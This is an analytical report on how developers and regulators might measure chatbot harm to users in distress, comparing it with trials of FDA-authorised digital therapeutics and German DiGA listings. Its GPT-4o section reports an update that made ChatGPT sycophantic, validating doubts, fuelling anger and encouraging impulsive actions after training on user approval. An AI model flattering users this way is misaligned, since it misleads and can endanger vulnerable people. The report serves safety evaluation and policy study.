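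Some harm never appears in a chat log, so users and families need a way to report it. Anthropic has internal procedures for safety concerns that it receives from users or third parties. The 185 accounts in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* came through a web form run by a support group, the Human Line Project. Relatives, partners and friends were 38 percentage points more likely than the affected people to mention a loss of insight, meaning that the person did not recognise their beliefs as a problem. A form open only to account holders would miss much of this. Reports also need dates so that the developer can match them to a version, but only 86 of the 185 accounts included when the harm began.

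Staff should then find out what happened to the people in these reports and to random samples of flagged and unflagged users.

Finally, the developer needs a written rule, set in advance, for which result triggers action, who decides and how quickly. OpenAI seems to have had no such rule for distress in early 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article reprinted in Khaleej Times, reports that the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. After the trial with MIT, the article reports, safety researchers wanted to suggest breaks to people in very long sessions, but some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea stalled for months.

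### What a classifier's errors do to reported rates

Suppose that 0.15% of the 10 million users in the running example write about suicidal planning in a given week. The classifier flags 90% of those users (its sensitivity) and leaves 99% of everyone else unflagged (its specificity).

| Users | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing about suicidal planning | 15,000 | 13,500 | 1,500 |
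| Everyone else | 9,985,000 | 99,850 | 9,885,150 |
| **All users** | **10,000,000** | **113,350** | **9,886,650** |

Only about 12% of the flagged users are true cases. The classifier flags 1.13% of all users, more than seven times the true share. A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them:

*true share* = (*flagged share* − *false-positive rate*) / (*sensitivity* − *false-positive rate*)

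The false-positive rate is 100% minus the specificity, or 1% here, and the formula recovers the true share of 0.15%. But a small error in the specificity changes the result a lot. If the specificity were really 98.9%, the true share would be only 0.04% for the same number of flags.

Trends are just as easy to misread. If suicidal planning doubled among users, the flagged share would rise by only 12%, to 1.27%. If users stayed the same but the developer raised the classifier's specificity to 99.5%, the flagged share would fall by 44%, which could be mistaken for a large improvement in safety. The developer can avoid this confusion by running the old and new classifiers on the same conversations and publishing both results.

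Missed cases are harder to count. In the example, there is one missed case for every 6,600 unflagged users, so clinicians who checked 1,000 of those users would probably find none. By the rule of three, there could still be up to about 30,000 missed cases, twice the number of true cases. Clinicians can find more by reading conversations that scored just below the cutoff, but a user who refers to suicide only by a euphemism may score near zero.

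### What companies have published about users in distress

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The table also shows how often replies met OpenAI's standards in automated tests of difficult conversations, and how much less often clinicians saw undesired replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

| Sign | Weekly users | Messages | Replies that met the standard, previous GPT-5 and new GPT-5 | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o |
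|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% and 92% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% and 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% and 97% | 42% |

The first row covers "possible signs of mental health emergencies". In the second row, OpenAI counted users whose conversations contained explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Its message figure for that row also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Emotional reliance means potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT, for example at the expense of relationships or obligations. Some users are counted in more than one row. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at about that time, so 0.15% would be around 1.2 million people a week.

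OpenAI did not give the classifiers' sensitivity or specificity, though it said it had accepted some false alarms to miss fewer cases. If 0.15% is the raw flagged share, the specificity must be at least 99.85%, since false alarms alone would otherwise exceed 0.15%. If OpenAI corrected the figure for classifier errors, the result depends on error rates that outsiders cannot check.

OpenAI also estimated that in real traffic, replies that fell short of its standards became 65% less common for psychosis, mania and suicide, and about 80% less common for emotional reliance. It did not publish the starting rates, so a 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. With more than a million users involved each week, that difference is large. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of ratings.

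Moore and colleagues recommend "a healthy uncertainty" about any proportion obtained by using a model to classify chats, and want companies to check such figures by hand and publish their methods. OpenAI warned that its later figures might not be comparable with earlier ones.

Newer company figures are mostly test results. In a 2026 post, OpenAI reported that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant had improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. Anthropic's December 2025 post gives test scores but no share of users in distress. The closest equivalent is in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations. About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. These are shares of conversations,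 so they aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's shares of users.

Developers should report figures for teenagers separately, and OpenAI released its first report on teen use in October 2026. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers both that report and the failed alerts. Detecting danger is of little use if the warning never reaches parents, so developers should also send test alerts through the whole system.

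### Why flagged conversations measure exposure

A flagged conversation shows that someone who seemed to be at risk used the chatbot, but not that the chatbot made matters worse. If distressed people trusted a chatbot more, more of them would tell it about suicidal thoughts, and the number of flags would rise even if the conversations helped. The number could also fall because an update made the chatbot preachy and people stopped mentioning those thoughts.

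Sharma and colleagues use the word "potential" because they could rarely see what users did after a conversation. In a few cases they found evidence of actual harm, such as users who sent messages Claude had drafted and later wrote "it wasn't me". But most people who regret such a message probably don't go back and tell the chatbot.

Donated transcripts linked to health records could show what happened to users after their conversations. Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians file brief reports of suspected chatbot-related episodes and invite those patients to donate their transcripts. Researchers would then look for hospital admissions, compulsory treatment, changes in medication and self-harm.

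Suppose 100,000 people donate their chats, and 450 of them attempt suicide within six months. The classifier had flagged 5,000 donors, of whom 200 made an attempt, compared with 250 of the 95,000 it had not flagged. Flagged users were therefore about 15 times as likely to attempt suicide, but the classifier missed more than half of those who did, which transcripts alone could not have shown. Researchers could also check whether people fared better after some kinds of reply than others, although distress would confound that comparison.

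Families can sometimes donate the chat logs of people who have died, as relatives did for some of the logs that Moore and colleagues studied.

### Keeping some users on the old version

When a developer releases an update, it can keep a random group of users on the old version. This holdback group lets the developer continue comparing the two versions after release. Outside events such as exam season or major news affect both groups, and the same classifier is used on both sets of chats. Where possible, it should be applied to users' messages rather than the assistant's, because a new version's wording could change how often the classifier makes mistakes.

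In the running example, a 2% holdback would contain 200,000 people, far more than the 2,100 completed questionnaires per group needed to test the loneliness margin. It would be much less useful for detecting changes in rare events. If the update raised the share of users writing about suicidal planning from 0.15% to 0.18%, a comparison of flagged shares would detect the change only about one time in five, because so many flags are false. With a specificity of 99.9%, it would detect the change about seven times in ten.

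A developer can also leave the same group on the old version through several updates. This would reveal a slow decline that pairwise comparisons miss. The developer should still give urgent safety fixes to both groups. People kept on an outdated product may switch to a competitor. No company appears to have published a long holdback comparison that measured users' well-being.

### Checking the data repeatedly without false alarms

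Developers will want to look at the results every week, which at the usual 5% threshold gives about a one in three chance of a false alarm within a year. Sequential analysis sets a stricter threshold that allows for repeated looks. One version of it calculates

*L* = *r*<sup>*x*</sup> × *e*<sup>−(*r* − 1)*E*</sup>

Here *x* is the number of serious failures so far, *E* is the number expected if nothing has changed, and *r* is the increase that the developer wants to detect. *L* measures how much better the data fit that increase than no change. If nothing has changed, the chance that *L* will ever reach 20 is at most 5%, however often anyone checks it.

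Suppose clinicians would normally confirm 10 serious failures a week, and the developer wants to detect a 50% increase, so *r* is 1.5. The clinicians confirm 14 in the first week, 17 in the second and 15 in the third. *L* is about 2 after one week, 13 after two and 39 after three, so the alarm sounds in week three. The guarantee depends on the expected number being right and failures occurring independently. If the expected number comes from a small holdback group, the calculation must also account for random variation in that group.

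Silence from the alarm does not establish safety, because weak data may never trigger it. A safety claim still needs a non-inferiority test.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update shows that a harmful change can pass both offline tests and a test with users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, so it flattered and agreed with users too readily. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

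The update did well in offline tests, but none of them specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives a small random group of users the new version and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users.

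Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, summarising New York Times reporting, says the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version too sycophantic. It adds that this version won the A/B tests because users came back more often.

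The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Users' approval was misleading here because it favoured the version that did more to please them. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in feedback on Claude, where conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm got more thumbs-up ratings than average. A longer A/B test with the same measures would probably have made the company more confident in the same wrong conclusion. The company needed to measure a different outcome, such as whether users still considered evidence against their own views after a chat.

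OpenAI caught this problem within days because the flattery was blatant. A subtler change might have gone unnoticed. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, most of the harms with a known starting date began between April and September 2025, but this does not show that the withdrawn update caused them. The update was live for less than a week, ChatGPT gained memory across chats in the same month, and the number of users was growing.

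### When an update voids earlier evidence

A safety claim applies to one version of a model, so strictly speaking any change invalidates it. Running a new trial after every change would be impractical, since OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year. A reasonable compromise is to keep relying on old evidence if the change could not plausibly affect the harm in the claim and new tests find no relevant difference. The developer must test the whole update together, because each part of the April update to GPT-4o had looked beneficial on its own.

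How much two versions of a model appear to differ in safety depends on the test. In a December 2025 post, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 replied appropriately to 97.2% of single messages about suicide or self-harm that involved clear risk, and Opus 4.5 to 98.6%. In longer conversations, the scores were 56% and 86%. When the models had to take over real conversations, some of which older versions had handled badly, the scores were 36% and 91%. Anthropic ran these tests without Claude's system prompt, so they measure the models' behavior rather than the product's.

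Donated chats can supply tests of this last kind. *DelusionEval* (2026) uses 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and measures how a model behaves when it continues them. Current chatbots still showed behaviours linked to such spirals. These tests show whether a new version can recover from an old version's mistakes, but not how often it would go wrong in a conversation it had handled from the start.

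The amount of new evidence should depend on the change.

| Change | Example | New evidence before full release |
|---|---|---|
| Little effect on ordinary replies | A crisis number for another country | Repeat the benchmarks and check that the feature works |
| Different tone, memory or instructions | A friendlier style | Also run long simulated chats and replayed conversations, have clinicians read the replies, and release to a small random group first |
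| A new model | GPT-4o to GPT-5 | Also run a randomised comparison of the versions for several weeks, measuring loneliness and sleep, and keep a holdback group afterwards |
| New users, a new purpose or a sign of serious harm | Opening an adult service to teenagers | Run a new trial against the comparator in the claim |

The developer should write this table before it knows what the next update will contain, much as makers of medical software do in what US regulators call a predetermined change control plan. It can release an urgent safety fix first and run the fuller tests afterwards. If a test fails or an alarm goes off, the developer should pause the release or restore the previous version while it investigates, because waiting for complete evidence would leave millions of people exposed.

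### Who sees the data

Companies see more of how their chatbots are used than anyone else, though a person reads only a tiny share of the chats. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) says that when its systems detect a user planning to harm others, a small team reviews the conversation and can ban the account. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that workers were also reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some with sensitive personal details, to improve OpenAI's models. Users who know that people may read their chats may hide the things that monitoring is most needed to detect.

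Independent researchers usually have to rely on donated chats or on what companies publish. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with wider access, in which teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. Claude answered the researchers' questions about each conversation, and the teams saw only categories and percentages. They were free to publish unwelcome findings, but Anthropic could review their work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy.

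This arrangement protected privacy well. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. But the researchers could not check a category against the underlying chats, and Anthropic removed the results of one Oxford question because it suspected that its wording had produced misleading categories. Each study also drew a separate random sample, so nobody could follow a person over time or link chats to health records. The three teams studied collaboration, feelings and productivity. The same method could estimate how often risky conversations occur, but it could not show what happened to the users.

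A regulator needs the classifier's error rates, the holdback results and the adverse events for each version, plus the power to have independent clinicians check a random sample of conversations. It does not need access to everyone's chats. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised adverse events with researchers and public health authorities through secure repositories. They would include borderline cases in which nobody reported harm, because comparing these with serious cases could reveal early warning signs.

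## What evidence regulators accepted for digital therapeutics

Regulators have already decided how much evidence to require for some health software simpler than conversational AI. A digital therapeutic is software that claims to treat a disease and that a regulator reviews on clinical evidence. Most digital therapeutics for mental health deliver fixed lessons or exercises on a phone, usually by prescription. By November 2025 the FDA had authorised fewer than twenty digital devices for mental health, none of which used AI, according to its *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025).

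### The De Novo and 510(k) routes

A company with a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device can ask the FDA for a De Novo classification. If the FDA decides that the benefits outweigh the risks, it authorises the product and writes requirements, called special controls, that later products of the same kind must also meet. A later company can then use the 510(k) route, which requires it to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate.

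reSET, an app for substance use disorder, took the De Novo route in 2017. The makers of Somryst (for insomnia) and Rejoyn (for depression) then used reSET as their predicate, and the maker of Motivista (for schizophrenia) used Rejoyn. It may seem odd to call a schizophrenia app equivalent to a depression app, but the FDA classes both as computerised behavioural therapy. The special controls for that class still require clinical data on each product, and the makers submitted at least one randomised trial for each of the four.

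A later product can still reach the market on weaker evidence. In 2020 the FDA authorised EndeavorRx, a video game for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), through the De Novo route, with evidence from a randomised trial. Citeline's *Gaming For Attention* noted that this opened the less stringent 510(k) route to similar products. In 2024 the FDA cleared EndeavorOTC, an adult version, for sale without a prescription. All 221 adults in its trial played the game, according to Medical Device Network's *Akali swings FDA approval for first ADHD treatment game*, so there was no control group. The special controls for ADHD software require a validated measure and a record of adverse events, but not a control group.

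The table shows the main trials behind five products.

| Product | People and length of treatment | Control | Main result, product and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| reSET (2017) | 507 adults, 12 weeks | Usual treatment | Abstinent in weeks 9 to 12: 29.7% and 16.0% |
| Somryst (2020) | 1,149 and 303 adults, 9 weeks | Websites without the treatment | Fall in insomnia score (0 to 28): 8.6 and 2.9; 7.8 and 2.9 |
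| EndeavorRx (2020) | 348 children, 4 weeks | A different video game | Gain on a computer test of attention: 0.93 and 0.03 |
| Rejoyn (2024) | 386 adults, 6 weeks | A memory game with shapes | Fall in depression score (0 to 60): 9.0 and 7.3 |
| Motivista (2026) | 457 adults, 16 weeks | A matched app without the treatment | Fall in symptom score (0 to 36): 6.8 and 4.2 |

The FDA publishes its own reasoning for De Novo decisions. For 510(k) clearances, it publishes a letter and the company's summary, so outsiders can see what evidence it accepted but often not why.

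### reSET and the patients who did worse

Innolitics, a consultancy, reproduces the FDA's decision summary for reSET. The control group had about four to six hours of therapy a week. The reSET group had two hours less, worked through computer lessons instead, and could win prizes for finishing lessons and for drug-free urine tests. Most prizes were worth about $1, and a few $80 to $100. The reSET group's higher rate of abstinence could therefore have come from the lessons, the prizes or both. The FDA responded by authorising reSET only for use alongside a system of rewards.

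Patients whose main drug was an opioid did worse with reSET. At the end, 5.7% of them were abstinent, compared with 15.9% of those in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, since it was one of five such comparisons and involved 108 people. Or these patients may have needed the therapy hours that reSET replaced. The FDA excluded them from the approved use, which was a sensible precaution.

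Excluding these patients also raised the abstinence rate in the reSET group from 29.7% to 40.3%. The law firm Knobbe Martens gave only the higher figure in its account of the decision, and described a trial of 399 patients instead of 507.

The FDA reasoned that any abstinence helps people with this disorder, and that patients who stay in treatment longer give clinicians more chances to treat their other illnesses. About 28% of the reSET group dropped out of treatment, compared with 37% of the control group.

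### Somryst and missing participants

Pear Therapeutics, which made both reSET and Somryst, supported Somryst with two trials of an equivalent website. According to the company's summary, reproduced by Innolitics, the control group in the larger, Australian trial used a website about topics such as nutrition, with nothing about sleep.

After nine weeks, only 250 of the 574 people in the treatment group supplied insomnia scores, compared with 342 of 575 in the control group. Among those who did, 62.8% of the treatment group had improved enough to count as responders, compared with 14.0% of the control group. Even if everyone who did not answer had failed to improve, the treatment group would still have had the higher response rate, at 27% compared with 8%. In the smaller trial, at the University of Virginia, 91% of participants supplied scores, and the difference between the groups was only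 slightly smaller.

A safety claim would be harder to defend with so many people missing from the data, because those who got worse may have been the most likely to drop out.

### EndeavorRx and a computer test of attention

The control game in the EndeavorRx trial offered similar rewards but did not adapt its difficulty to the child in the same way. The main measure was a computer test of attention, the Test of Variables of Attention (TOVA). Children who played EndeavorRx improved on it, while the control group hardly changed. But the groups did not differ significantly on seven rating scales completed by parents or clinicians, according to the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces. Colder Carras, a researcher with no connection to the company, asked in an article on PsychiatryOnline whether the game would change how children got along with family and friends.

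TOVA is a surrogate outcome for the symptoms that lead children to see a doctor. The FDA accepted it but allowed only a narrow claim. The maker of EndeavorRx may claim that it improves attention "as measured by computer-based testing", but the label must also state that patients "may not display benefits in typical behavioral symptoms". The FDA also cited a study of 206 children whose behaviour ratings improved over a month of play, but that study had no randomised control group.

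A chatbot maker could make an equally narrow claim about a benchmark score without showing that any user was safer.

### Rejoyn and the choice of whom to count

Rejoyn combines short therapy lessons with a memory exercise that uses pictures of emotional faces. Its trial compared it with a sham app that took the same amount of time but used shapes instead of faces and had no therapy lessons. Participants were already taking antidepressants, and researchers did not tell them what the trial was meant to show.

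Otsuka, the maker, had planned to count only people who used their app at least once and completed at least one later assessment. Its summary to the FDA (2024) gives the results of this analysis and of one that counted everybody.

| Who counted | People | Extra improvement with Rejoyn | 95% confidence interval | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned main analysis | 354 | 1.78 points | −0.05 to 3.60 | 0.0568 |
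| Everyone randomised | 386 | 2.12 points | 0.32 to 3.93 | 0.0211 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the app had no effect. Otsuka had set the threshold at 0.049, so Rejoyn missed its main target. It would have met the target if Otsuka had planned to use the analysis of all participants as its main one. That analysis used multiple imputation, which fills in missing scores several times with plausible values predicted from the rest of the data.

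Counting everyone is usually the better method, and the FDA may have given it more weight for that reason. But a company that can choose between analyses after seeing the results has more than one chance to get a favourable one. Results on scales completed by patients and clinicians also favoured Rejoyn whichever way the company counted, though it did not adjust them for the number of comparisons. Four weeks after treatment ended, the advantage on the main scale had shrunk to about one point.

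The same freedom would be dangerous in a non-inferiority trial, because a developer could pick whichever set of participants kept the confidence interval inside the margin.

### Motivista and an argument about younger patients

The FDA (2026) cleared Motivista (CT-155) on 30 July 2026 to treat the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation and pleasure, in adults who also receive medication and outpatient care. The difference from the control app was 2.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.0), and the planned main analysis was clearly significant.

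Participants used the control app on 72% of days and Motivista on 61%, so the control was engaging enough to be believable. The trial did not closely resemble ordinary use, because participants received prompts to use the app and researchers monitored whether they did. Click Therapeutics, the maker, has described a further study, Enspirus, in a "real-world-like setting".

Only four participants were aged 18 to 21. Click argued that the approved use should still include this age group because the illness is the same in younger and older adults and both respond similarly to other treatments. The FDA accepted this argument, which depends on detailed knowledge of how one disease responds to treatment. Chatbot developers have no comparable knowledge to justify applying a finding about adults to teenagers.

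### How well the trials recorded harm

Methods for recording adverse events varied so much that the products' safety records are hard to compare. The special controls for behavioural therapy apps don't mention adverse events. Those for ADHD software require makers to "capture all adverse events" but don't specify how.

In the two Somryst trials, none of the 1,452 participants reported an adverse event. This is hard to believe if anyone asked them regularly, because in a group that large some people would have fallen ill within nine weeks by chance. The treatment also includes sleep restriction, which limits time in bed and often makes people sleepier at first. In the Rejoyn trial, researchers asked participants about adverse events by phone or video and recorded even colds and headaches.

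Motivista's safety results depended on how researchers collected them. Three people in the Motivista group reported a psychiatric adverse event to the research team, compared with six in the control group. But when researchers assessed suicidal thoughts and behaviour with a standard scale at scheduled visits, seven people in the Motivista group reported them, compared with four in the control group. At least four of those seven therefore do not appear among the psychiatric adverse events, perhaps because investigators saw brief suicidal thoughts as part of the illness.

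The two methods found differences in opposite directions, and chance could easily have produced either one. The rate of suicidal thoughts or behaviour was 1.8 times as high with Motivista, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 6. The trial excluded anyone with recent suicidal behaviour or with active suicidal thoughts that included a method or intent. In its summary, Click called the incidence "very low" in both groups, which is fair, but the trial could not rule out a large relative increase.

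Investigators also had to judge whether a product had caused each adverse event. In the reSET trial, they knew which patients were using the program and attributed none of those patients' adverse events to it, including suicide attempts. Comparing all adverse events in the two groups avoids relying on such judgements. In the reSET group, 14.5% of patients had an adverse event, compared with 11.5% of the control group. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 fewer patients per 100 having an event with reSET to 9 more. The higher rate may also be partly because the reSET group stayed in treatment longer and had more time to report events.

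One man using Motivista had two brief psychotic episodes, which the investigator called "possibly related" to the app and Click called unrelated. His illness causes such episodes even without the app, and there was no comparison group, so nobody could settle the disagreement.

The EndeavorRx trials recorded lower tolerance for frustration, a side effect that chatbot researchers might easily overlook. It affected 2.8% of players in the four-week trial and 13.1% in the study of 206 children, who played for two separate months. The FDA also named "screen addiction" and poorer sleep as possible risks, but its summary gives no separate results for either.

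All of these trials were too small to detect rare harms. None of the 228 people in Motivista's safety analysis had a serious adverse event that investigators blamed on the app, but by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 1 in 76. The makers also do not appear to have set a margin for harm in advance for any of the five products. They tried to show a benefit, and the FDA weighed it against whatever harms they had recorded.

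### Germany's provisional listings

Germany lets some products reach patients before their makers have proved a benefit. Doctors can prescribe listed digital health applications (DiGA, in the German abbreviation), and public health insurers pay for them. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) lists a product permanently if its maker already has good evidence. Otherwise it can list the product provisionally for a year of testing, which it often extends to two, according to a report published by the Bundestag, the German parliament.

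In its latest report, the *DiGA-Bericht gemäß § 33a Absatz 6 SGB V* for 2025, the national association of public health insurers, GKV-Spitzenverband, says that 34 products had moved from provisional to permanent listing. In its response to the report, BVMed, a trade association for medical technology, quotes from the same count that BfArM had removed 16 of 60 provisional listings. The table compares these figures with GKV-Spitzenverband's previous count and an older one published by the Bundestag, with missing figures calculated by subtraction.

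| Count | Listed provisionally | Later made permanent | Removed | Still in testing | Removed, as a share of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After just over three years | 45 | 14 | 6 | 25 | 30% |
| Previous report | 56 | 26 | 9 | 21 | 26% |
| Report for 2025 | 60 | 34 | 16 | 10 | 32% |

In each count, between a quarter and a third of the products with a final decision had failed to show a benefit. About one in five of the 34 successful products had to accept a narrower use, so roughly 27 of 50 kept their full original use.

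Removal does not show that a product was useless or harmful. A maker may have run a poor study or failed to recruit enough patients, and BVMed argues that some requirements are unclear or very demanding. BfArM generally accepts a product's European safety mark as proof of safety, so the testing period is mainly for showing benefit.

Permanent listing doesn't establish how well a product works in ordinary use. Makers of permanently listed products have consistently submitted randomised trials, according to Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung's *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026), an industry publication. But Peter Kolominsky-Rabas, co-author of a review described on the news service idw, argued that the measured benefits are seriously in doubt if the results do not generalise to everyday care. Germany's health ministry, the Bundesgesundheitsministerium, has drafted rules for measuring outcomes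 continuously while patients use a product and for BfArM to publish the results.

The German figures support early release only when makers must produce evidence by a deadline and a regulator removes products that don't. Otherwise the 16 failed products might still be on the list. Even with a deadline, patients spent a year or more using products that never showed a benefit, at prices the makers set themselves in the first year. Releasing a general-purpose chatbot early could do much more harm, because millions of people might use it before there was evidence on whether it harmed them.

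### Who paid for the trials

Public funders paid for much of Pear's evidence. The US National Institute on Drug Abuse ran the reSET trial, Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council sponsored the larger Somryst trial, and the US National Institute of Mental Health funded the smaller one.

Pear still filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, with three authorised products. BioWorld reported that Somryst sold for $3.9 million and that the sale of all the company's assets raised far less than its $32 million of debt. Pear's chief executive blamed insurers for refusing to pay for the products. The bankruptcy shows that a company can win authorisation and still be unable to earn back its costs, which gives investors little reason to fund the next trial. It is not evidence that Pear's trials were poor.

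Drug companies, including Otsuka, have since provided much of the money. Another, Boehringer Ingelheim, developed Motivista jointly with Click and invested $50 million in Click when it handed over full responsibility for the app, according to Open Minds' *Click Therapeutics & Boehringer Ingelheim Secure Series D Funding To Advance Commercialization*. In Germany, insurers also help by paying for a provisionally listed product while its maker gathers evidence. A small company making a therapy chatbot could face the same problem as Pear, but the largest chatbot developers can afford trials of this size.

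### What carries over to open-ended chatbots

Chatbot developers can adopt several of these practices directly. Rejoyn's missed target shows why they should choose the outcome, which participants to analyze and the method of analysis before seeing any results. The trials also show the value of a matched control group. People who used a sham version of Rejoyn improved about four-fifths as much as people who used the real app, so a study without that control group would have made Rejoyn look about five times as effective as it was.

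A narrow stated use also helps, because it limits the claim to people for whom there is evidence. For example, reSET excludes people who mainly use opioids. This exclusion works partly because reSET requires a prescription, so a doctor can turn those patients away. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot can write the same exclusion into its terms, but people who use opioids can still ask the chatbot for help.

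The approved products also have fixed content. A reviewer could read all 62 lessons in reSET, for example. The reSET trial tested a desktop program rather than the phone app, and the FDA accepted the results after a side-by-side comparison showed that the content was equivalent. Nobody can compare two versions of a chatbot this way, because chatbots generate most of their text during use.

Each digital therapeutic treats one condition, so researchers have an obvious main outcome and a short list of likely harms. A chatbot might discuss a user's insomnia, divorce and chest pain in a single week, and a trial that measured only insomnia would support a claim only about insomnia.

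Developers of digital therapeutics also have less freedom to change their software than chatbot companies do. The FDA's record for Rejoyn shows no authorised predetermined change control plan, so Otsuka has no advance permission to make changes that would normally need a new FDA review. Under the same restriction, a company that replaces its chatbot's model every few months could not rely on one trial for long.

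The makers restrict how people use these products. EndeavorRx locks after a daily session of about 25 minutes, and the FDA requires labels on all five products to warn against using them as stand-alone treatments. Their safety records therefore come from limited use alongside other care, and provide little evidence about someone who talks to a chatbot for four hours a night and has no doctor.

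## What evidence regulators may ask of generative AI

The FDA has authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but as of November 2026 none was a chatbot for mental health care. No past decision therefore shows what evidence a therapy chatbot built on generative AI would need. The best clues are a meeting of the FDA's advisers in November 2025, a discussion paper from August 2026, and the clearance of one generative product in another field of medicine.

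### Reasonable assurance and intended use

US law requires "reasonable assurance" that a medical device is safe and effective. Under the FDA's regulations, a device is safe if valid scientific evidence shows that its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended and with adequate warnings. It is effective if it will produce clinically significant results in a significant portion of the people it is for. The standard has no fixed margin for harm, so a device that makes some patients worse can pass if it helps enough others. A device that does no good should fail even if it is harmless.

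The standard applies only to medical devices, and whether software is a device depends mainly on its intended use. FDA staff infer this from how the company describes, designs and distributes the product. Software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease is a device, but software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease is not. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk devices, such as an app that offers people with a psychiatric condition a "skill of the day" for anxious moments. Makers of such products do not have to apply for review or register them, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025).

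A general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside the standard because its maker offers it as an assistant, even if many people use it as a therapist. The developer in the running example would not have to give the FDA evidence about loneliness or suicide attempts. A company that advertises its chatbot as a treatment for depression needs FDA review, so companies have an incentive to serve the same people without mentioning depression.

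Purpose-built chatbots can also stay outside the standard if their makers call them wellness products. At the FDA's public hearing in November 2025, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI argued that products such as Ash are low-risk and that existing rules are enough. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research group NCHR, replied in effect that the line between wellness and medical products is flawed, because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Ash's year-long study gives her argument some support, because it enrolled only people with at least moderate depression or anxiety, the kind of people a medical device would treat.

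### What the FDA's advisers wanted in November 2025

At a meeting on 6 November 2025, the FDA consulted its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts whose advice is not binding. The FDA asked about a hypothetical prescription chatbot that imitates a human therapist and treats major depression in adults aged 22 and over. The hypothetical patient was sometimes tearful and had repeatedly refused therapy, but was willing to try software. The FDA then asked how the committee's answers would change if the maker sold the chatbot without a prescription or offered it to younger patients.

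The table summarises the answers in FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

| Version of the product | Committee's view of the risk | Evidence it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription, for adults with a diagnosis | Substantial, but with real benefits for access to care | Better comparators than a waiting list, few exclusions, measures of daily functioning, and the rate of missed safety events |
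| No prescription, for adults with a diagnosis | Significantly higher, so only for mild depression | Results as good as under supervision, long-term safety data, and a reliable check of the diagnosis |
| No prescription, and the chatbot makes the diagnosis | Substantially greater again | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses and extensive randomised trials |
| The same, for several conditions that involve sadness | The highest | A very high bar, with long research and close monitoring in real use |
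| Prescription, for patients aged 21 or younger | Substantially greater than for adults | Large controlled trials that involve child mental-health specialists |

The fourth version is closest to what people already do with general-purpose chatbots. Its imagined user feels sad, has no diagnosis and has not seen a clinician. The committee would therefore require the most evidence for a use that currently requires none if the chatbot's maker does not claim to offer treatment.

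The committee doubted that waiting lists, which the Therabot trial used, were good controls. In its briefing for the meeting, the FDA preferred a sham or active control because many people in behavioural trials improve on a placebo. Such a control is hard to design for a chatbot. A sham version could chat pleasantly without using therapy techniques, but friendly conversation may account for some of the benefit. It may also cause some of the harm, for example by keeping people from their friends, and a trial comparing two friendly chatbots would miss that harm. A third group receiving usual care would solve the problem but make the trial larger.

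According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), committee members discussing non-prescription use wanted independent investigators to run high-quality trials "over a substantial duration of time" to demonstrate safety, but they did not specify how long. They also suggested that trials may need to show that an autonomous chatbot performs as well as one with human involvement.

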